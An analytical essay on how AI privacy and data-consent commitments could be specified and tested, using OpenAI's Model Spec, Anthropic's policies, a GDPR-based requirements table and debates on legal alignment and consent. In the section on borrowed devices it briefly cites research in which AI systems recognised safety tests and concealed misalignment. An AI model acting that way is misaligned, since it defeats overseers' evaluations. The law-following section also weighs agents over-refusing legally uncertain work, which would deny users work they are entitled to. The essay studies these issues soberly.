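OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. One rule, which neither users nor developers can override, forbids a model to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. The model may give a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. Another rule forbids sharing private data, or opening new access to it, without explicit authorisation. The model should treat information as confidential unless something marks it as shareable.

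These rules are specific enough to test, but a crude test would flag acceptable answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and telephone numbers. The model should comply because the user already has the data, but a program that counted telephone numbers in the model's answers would report a violation.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) limits what businesses can instruct its model, Claude, to do in their products. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default never help with clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection. Claude should therefore refuse if a shop tells it to collect customers' telephone numbers secretly. Because the rule covers only clearly illegal actions, it excludes most disputes about consent, such as whether a fee is appropriate. Anthropic generally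 prefers good judgement to strict rules, although this makes the model's behaviour somewhat harder for others to evaluate.

Both documents are mainly about the model. What a company collects, keeps and trains on is a matter for its privacy policies, terms and settings. For example, Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes limits on its web crawler, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains the choice about training that it introduced that August. The published statements differ greatly in who could check them:

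| Statement | Who could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models don't reveal private information | Anyone, with test questions | What is private depends partly on context |
| Claude doesn't help with clearly illegal data collection | Anyone who builds a test product on Claude | Someone has to decide what is clearly illegal |
| Anthropic's crawler stays out of password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt | Website owners, from their server logs | The logs don't cover copies from other sources |
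| Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training | Someone with access to its training records | Outsiders can't see the records |
| OpenAI is committed to safeguarding people's privacy | Nobody | No procedure gives a yes or a no |

OpenAI has tested the first kind of statement systematically. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, so it can easily miss a fault. A model that breaks a rule half the time would still pass three conversations in a row one time in eight.

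GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in what is available. A model's answers rarely reveal which conversations it was trained on, so an auditor checking rules about training needs evidence about the developer's processes.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers as of May 2025. The policies often lacked essential information, and the information they did contain could be hard to find. OpenAI, for example, relied on at least six separate policies. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to train on children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely.

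Published rules also change. In June 2024 Anthropic stated that it did not train its generative models on users' data without their explicit permission (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August 2025 it showed users a notice with the training switch set to "on". Checking a promise about a particular conversation therefore requires knowing which version of the rules applied that day, just as a consent record must include the text the person saw.

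### A specification for training on conversations

Suppose a European chatbot provider wants to train on its users' conversations and relies on their consent. Its specification might look like this, with "D" for "data" and articles and recitals from the GDPR:

| | Requirement | Source | Test | What remains for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A conversation enters training only under an earlier, recorded agreement to training | Articles 6 and 7(1) | Tool with access to the provider's logs | Whether the recorded click was valid consent |
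| D2 | The setting is off until the user turns it on | *Planet49* | Tool that opens new accounts and reads the setting | Whether the screen steers users |
| D3 | Users who refuse get an equally good service | Recital 42 | Tool in part, by comparing accounts | Which differences are a detriment |
| D4 | Each purpose has its own setting | Recitals 32 and 43 | Inspector for the screen, tool for the logs | Where one purpose ends and another begins |
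| D5 | At least 80% of users can say what they agreed to | Article 4(11), with the provider's own threshold | User study | The questions and the threshold |
| D6 | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing and stops training on the user's conversations within seven days | Article 7(3), with the provider's own deadline | Inspector for the steps, tool for the deadline | Whether seven days is too long, and what to do about existing models |
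| D7 | Whatever the user chose, the provider removes details that identify other people | Articles 6 and 9 | Tool in part, with planted details | Who is identifiable, and which legal basis covers the rest |
| D8 | Each training run has a list of its conversations and the agreement behind each one | Article 7(1) | Inspector with a tool | Whether the list is complete |
| D9 | People use the finished model only for the purposes named in the request | Article 5(1)(b) | None for a general-purpose model | Almost everything |

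If the provider relied on legitimate interest instead, D1 and D2 would go further than the law.

An enforcer can apply D1 and the deadline in D6 with one formula, for model m, conversation c and user u:

trains(m, c, u) IMPLIES ONCE[at most 7 days ago] ( NOT withdraws(u, training) SINCE agrees(u, training) )

The formula above means that the provider may train on a conversation only if the user's agreement was in force at some moment in the past seven days. A simpler rule would allow training while the agreement is in force and for seven days after any withdrawal. But suppose Alice withdraws in February and clicks "withdraw" again in June because she isn't sure the first click worked. The simpler rule would permit another week of training on her old conversations, while the formula would still prohibit it.

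Large training runs can last for weeks, so the log must record when a run reads each conversation, not only when the run starts. The seven-day deadline also carries a legal risk, because the GDPR provides no grace period after a withdrawal and a provider that could stop sooner would find it hard to justify taking the full seven days.

D3 needs statistics, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose testers send 1,000 questions from an account that agreed to training and 1,000 from one that refused, and 80% of the answers are good in both cases. The 95% margin of error for the difference is:

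1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.035

The refusing account could still be getting good answers about 3.5 percentage points less often. To reduce the margin to one point, the testers would need about 12,300 questions per account. No number of questions can prove that the difference is exactly zero, so D3 has to set a maximum acceptable difference. Someone must also decide what counts as worse service. If users who agree get 20 extra messages a day, the provider may call this a reward, but users who refuse may see it as a penalty.

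For D5, the provider could ask users whether it now trains on their conversations, how long it keeps them, and whether withdrawal removes them from existing models. The last question is probably the hardest, since people may expect "withdraw" to undo training that has already happened.

To check D7, testers could plant the names of 1,000 invented relatives, doctors and colleagues in test conversations and count how many remain after filtering. Even if none do, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because the 95% upper confidence limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n. At that rate, the filter would miss about 30,000 names in ten million similar mentions.

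An inspector can check D8 by picking at random conversations from the list and looking up the agreement for each. The provider could still have trained on a copy that isn't on the list. To rule this out, the inspector has to watch the training run or rely on a record that the provider can't falsify.

### The specification applied to a real choice

The choice Anthropic gave users in August 2025 is a useful test case, although the company may not have relied on consent under the GDPR. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. They could continue with either answer, so the choice passes the most basic part of D3, but it fails D2 because the switch was already on.

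D4 is harder to apply. A single setting covered both improving Claude and strengthening safeguards against scams and abuse. Anthropic could describe both as making its models better. A user who would gladly let her writing help detect scams, but not improve a commercial product, could not choose that. Users also couldn't allow training without accepting much longer storage.

The choice applied to new and resumed chats. If Alice agrees in September and reopens a chat from March, the formula for D1 permits training on it, because she agreed first. But if the older messages also enter training, she may not realise that reopening the chat has this effect. D5 would reveal this only if the study included a question about it.

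Users can change the setting at any time, but the announcement gives no deadline for the change to take effect, so an auditor would have nothing to compare with the seven days in D6. For D7, Anthropic describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data but doesn't say how often they fail. An auditor couldn't settle D6, D7 or D8 from the announcement alone.

### Devices that could work for AI systems

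Several of the specification's techniques don't depend on chatbots or training. The simplest is to name a test for every requirement. OpenAI's general commitment to privacy would then stand out, because its test would be listed as "none". For this to work, each test has to resemble real use. The test by Guo and Wolfe uses only text conversations, so it can't show whether an agent with access to Alice's mail would forward her sister's letter.

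The system must also behave the same way when nobody is testing it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed that they were misaligned. A website can also treat testers differently, but only if someone programs it to.

The GDPR places the burden of proof on whoever uses the data. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that it was allowed to train on a conversation, and an agent's operator would have to show that the agent was allowed to open a file. This is sensible because developers and operators hold most of the evidence. The rule works only if an outsider can examine that evidence and missing records count against them. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping no logs.

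The Model Spec already uses refusal as a default. A model should treat unmarked information as confidential, and it should do nothing if two of the rules that nobody can override conflict. This protects people only if doing nothing is harmless, which isn't always true when an agent is halfway through moving someone's files. The model must also notice that it lacks permission, because it won't apply the default if it wrongly believes it has permission.

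If people can give separate permission for each purpose, the system has to keep those purposes separate. A database can do this with labels, and an agent can have different access for different tasks. A trained model can't, so if Alice lets a developer use her data to train a spam detector but not a writing assistant, the developer needs two models, or at least two training runs, which would cost more.

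Records of an agent's work need to include the permission as well as the action. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly gave it authority. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or organisation and writing machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates as the agent acts. The system would also keep records and allow the agent's authority to be revoked. They list empirical validation as an open question, so it is too early to tell whether this would work across many companies.

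Consent to access is the easiest kind to revoke. If Alice cancels an agent's access to her mail, its next request should fail, unless a saved password, copied file or helper agent gives it another way to reach the mail. Consent to training can be revoked reliably only before the model trains on the data, because removing the data's influence afterwards is very difficult.

The easiest practice for AI safety to borrow is listing what nobody can check. Santos and colleagues marked one of their 22 requirements as untestable from outside, and declined to guarantee that their technical requirements were complete, because technology keeps changing. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that their tests leave out images and agents. Such a list is useful only if it affects decisions. If customers and regulators ignore it, it merely gives the developer an excuse. A hospital, for example, might use the list to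 refuse an agent access to patient files until the developer had a test for that use.

### Should AI systems follow the law itself?

Borrowing legal devices is part of a wider research programme that Kolt and colleagues call *legal alignment*, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A system could follow the content of the law, use legal methods of interpretation when its instructions are unclear, or have a structure modelled on legal institutions. The devices from consent law mostly belong to the last approach, as does the proposal that agents should owe their users the loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary.

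Kolt and colleagues argue that law has a legitimacy that company rules lack. In a democracy, lawmakers have to act in public and courts give reasons, whereas developers write most of the rules for their models with little public input. Legal rules are also more detailed than a principle such as "uphold fairness", because courts test them in real disputes. *Planet49* supports this argument, because a company whose own rules governed consent would have had little reason to give up pre-ticked boxes. But a specification based on the law can include details that lack this legitimacy, such as the 80% in D5 and the seven days in D6, which no legislature chose.

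O'Keefe and colleagues make a stronger demand, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and analyses. They think advanced AI agents should have a general obligation to obey the law and should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. They draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent remains bound by the law, so that an employer can't profit from harm by having someone else do it. If Alice may not send a human assistant to copy a colleague's medical file, she shouldn't be able to send an AI agent either.

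This works well when the law is clear. When it's doubtful that consent is valid, the agent would have to answer a question that courts haven't settled. It would refuse a great deal of ordinary work if it rejected all data whose legal basis was uncertain, but rejecting only what was plainly illegal would mean accepting most of the designs that regulators and companies are still arguing about.

The agent also has to determine which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues mention that this could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or anyone its actions affect. According to King and colleagues, California has the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States, but it doesn't prohibit the collection of personal data. Training chatbots on users' data by default may therefore be acceptable there, while the same default could not count as consent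 in Germany. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound for good behaviour, but for data use that lower bound can change when the user moves to another jurisdiction.

Turning the law into instructions can also introduce errors. Wiles argues that people can govern an AI system without understanding its reasoning, if they state what it must and must not do and then check whether it complied. In his trial, GPT-4 translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but expressed the wrong rule, and two of these placed an obligation on the wrong people. Newer models would probably do better, but the fact that code runs would still not be evidence that it expresses the right rule.

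*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns against assuming that the legal order will adapt by itself to very capable AI. It quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines which operate properly "are not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law." This description fits an enforcer better than a language model, which can learn a rule and still break it occasionally. Kolt and colleagues allow for both by treating a formal guarantee and a stated probability of compliance as alternative levels of assurance.

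### Is consent the wrong thing to copy?

Some privacy scholars would object to starting from consent. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that people can't manage their privacy through one decision after another. Too many organisations ask, and the harm often comes from combining data that seemed harmless when people gave it away, which they can't foresee when they agree. King and colleagues cite an estimate that people would need hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies that apply to them, and note that a conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more context than a form or a search.

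In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described another problem, which better information wouldn't solve. They called it the "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who disclose something about themselves let others infer the same thing about everyone else.

Suppose 200,000 of the chatbot provider's million users agree to let it train on their conversations. Some of them discuss both their shopping and their pregnancies, so a model can learn which purchases tend to go with pregnancy. It can then make a good guess about whether Alice is pregnant from a single question about vitamins, although she refused training and never mentioned a pregnancy. This could happen even if the provider met D1 to D8 in full. Alice's refusal kept her conversations out of the model but did almost nothing to prevent the guess, and the users who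 agreed had no right to decide for her.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the method doesn't depend on the norm. Lawmakers could forbid certain uses whether or not anyone consents, and engineers could specify that prohibition in the same way. For example:

infers(m, q, health) IMPLIES disclosed(q, health) OR treats(m, q)

Under this rule, model m may draw conclusions about the health of person q only if she has disclosed the condition or the model is part of her medical treatment. Like D1, the rule needs a legal source, a test and a note of what is left to judgement. Testers could recruit volunteers with known conditions, give the model only ordinary facts about them, and see whether it infers the conditions when nobody has asked about health. The company would have to prove compliance, keep records and list what it couldn't test.

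The other devices (refusal by default, separate permissions and revocability) need more adaptation because they assume that somebody is entitled to say yes or no. For inferences about a whole population, that person or group could be a regulator or an elected body of users, but neither could follow every person's wishes.

The method also favours some norms over others more than the reply suggests. An enforcer can observe the events covered by a rule about individual conversations. But when a million conversations together make people easier to predict, no single log entry records the harm, and the event "infers" may happen inside the model without being logged. A developer who started with what the tools can check would probably write another rule about clicks and leave the rule about inference for later.
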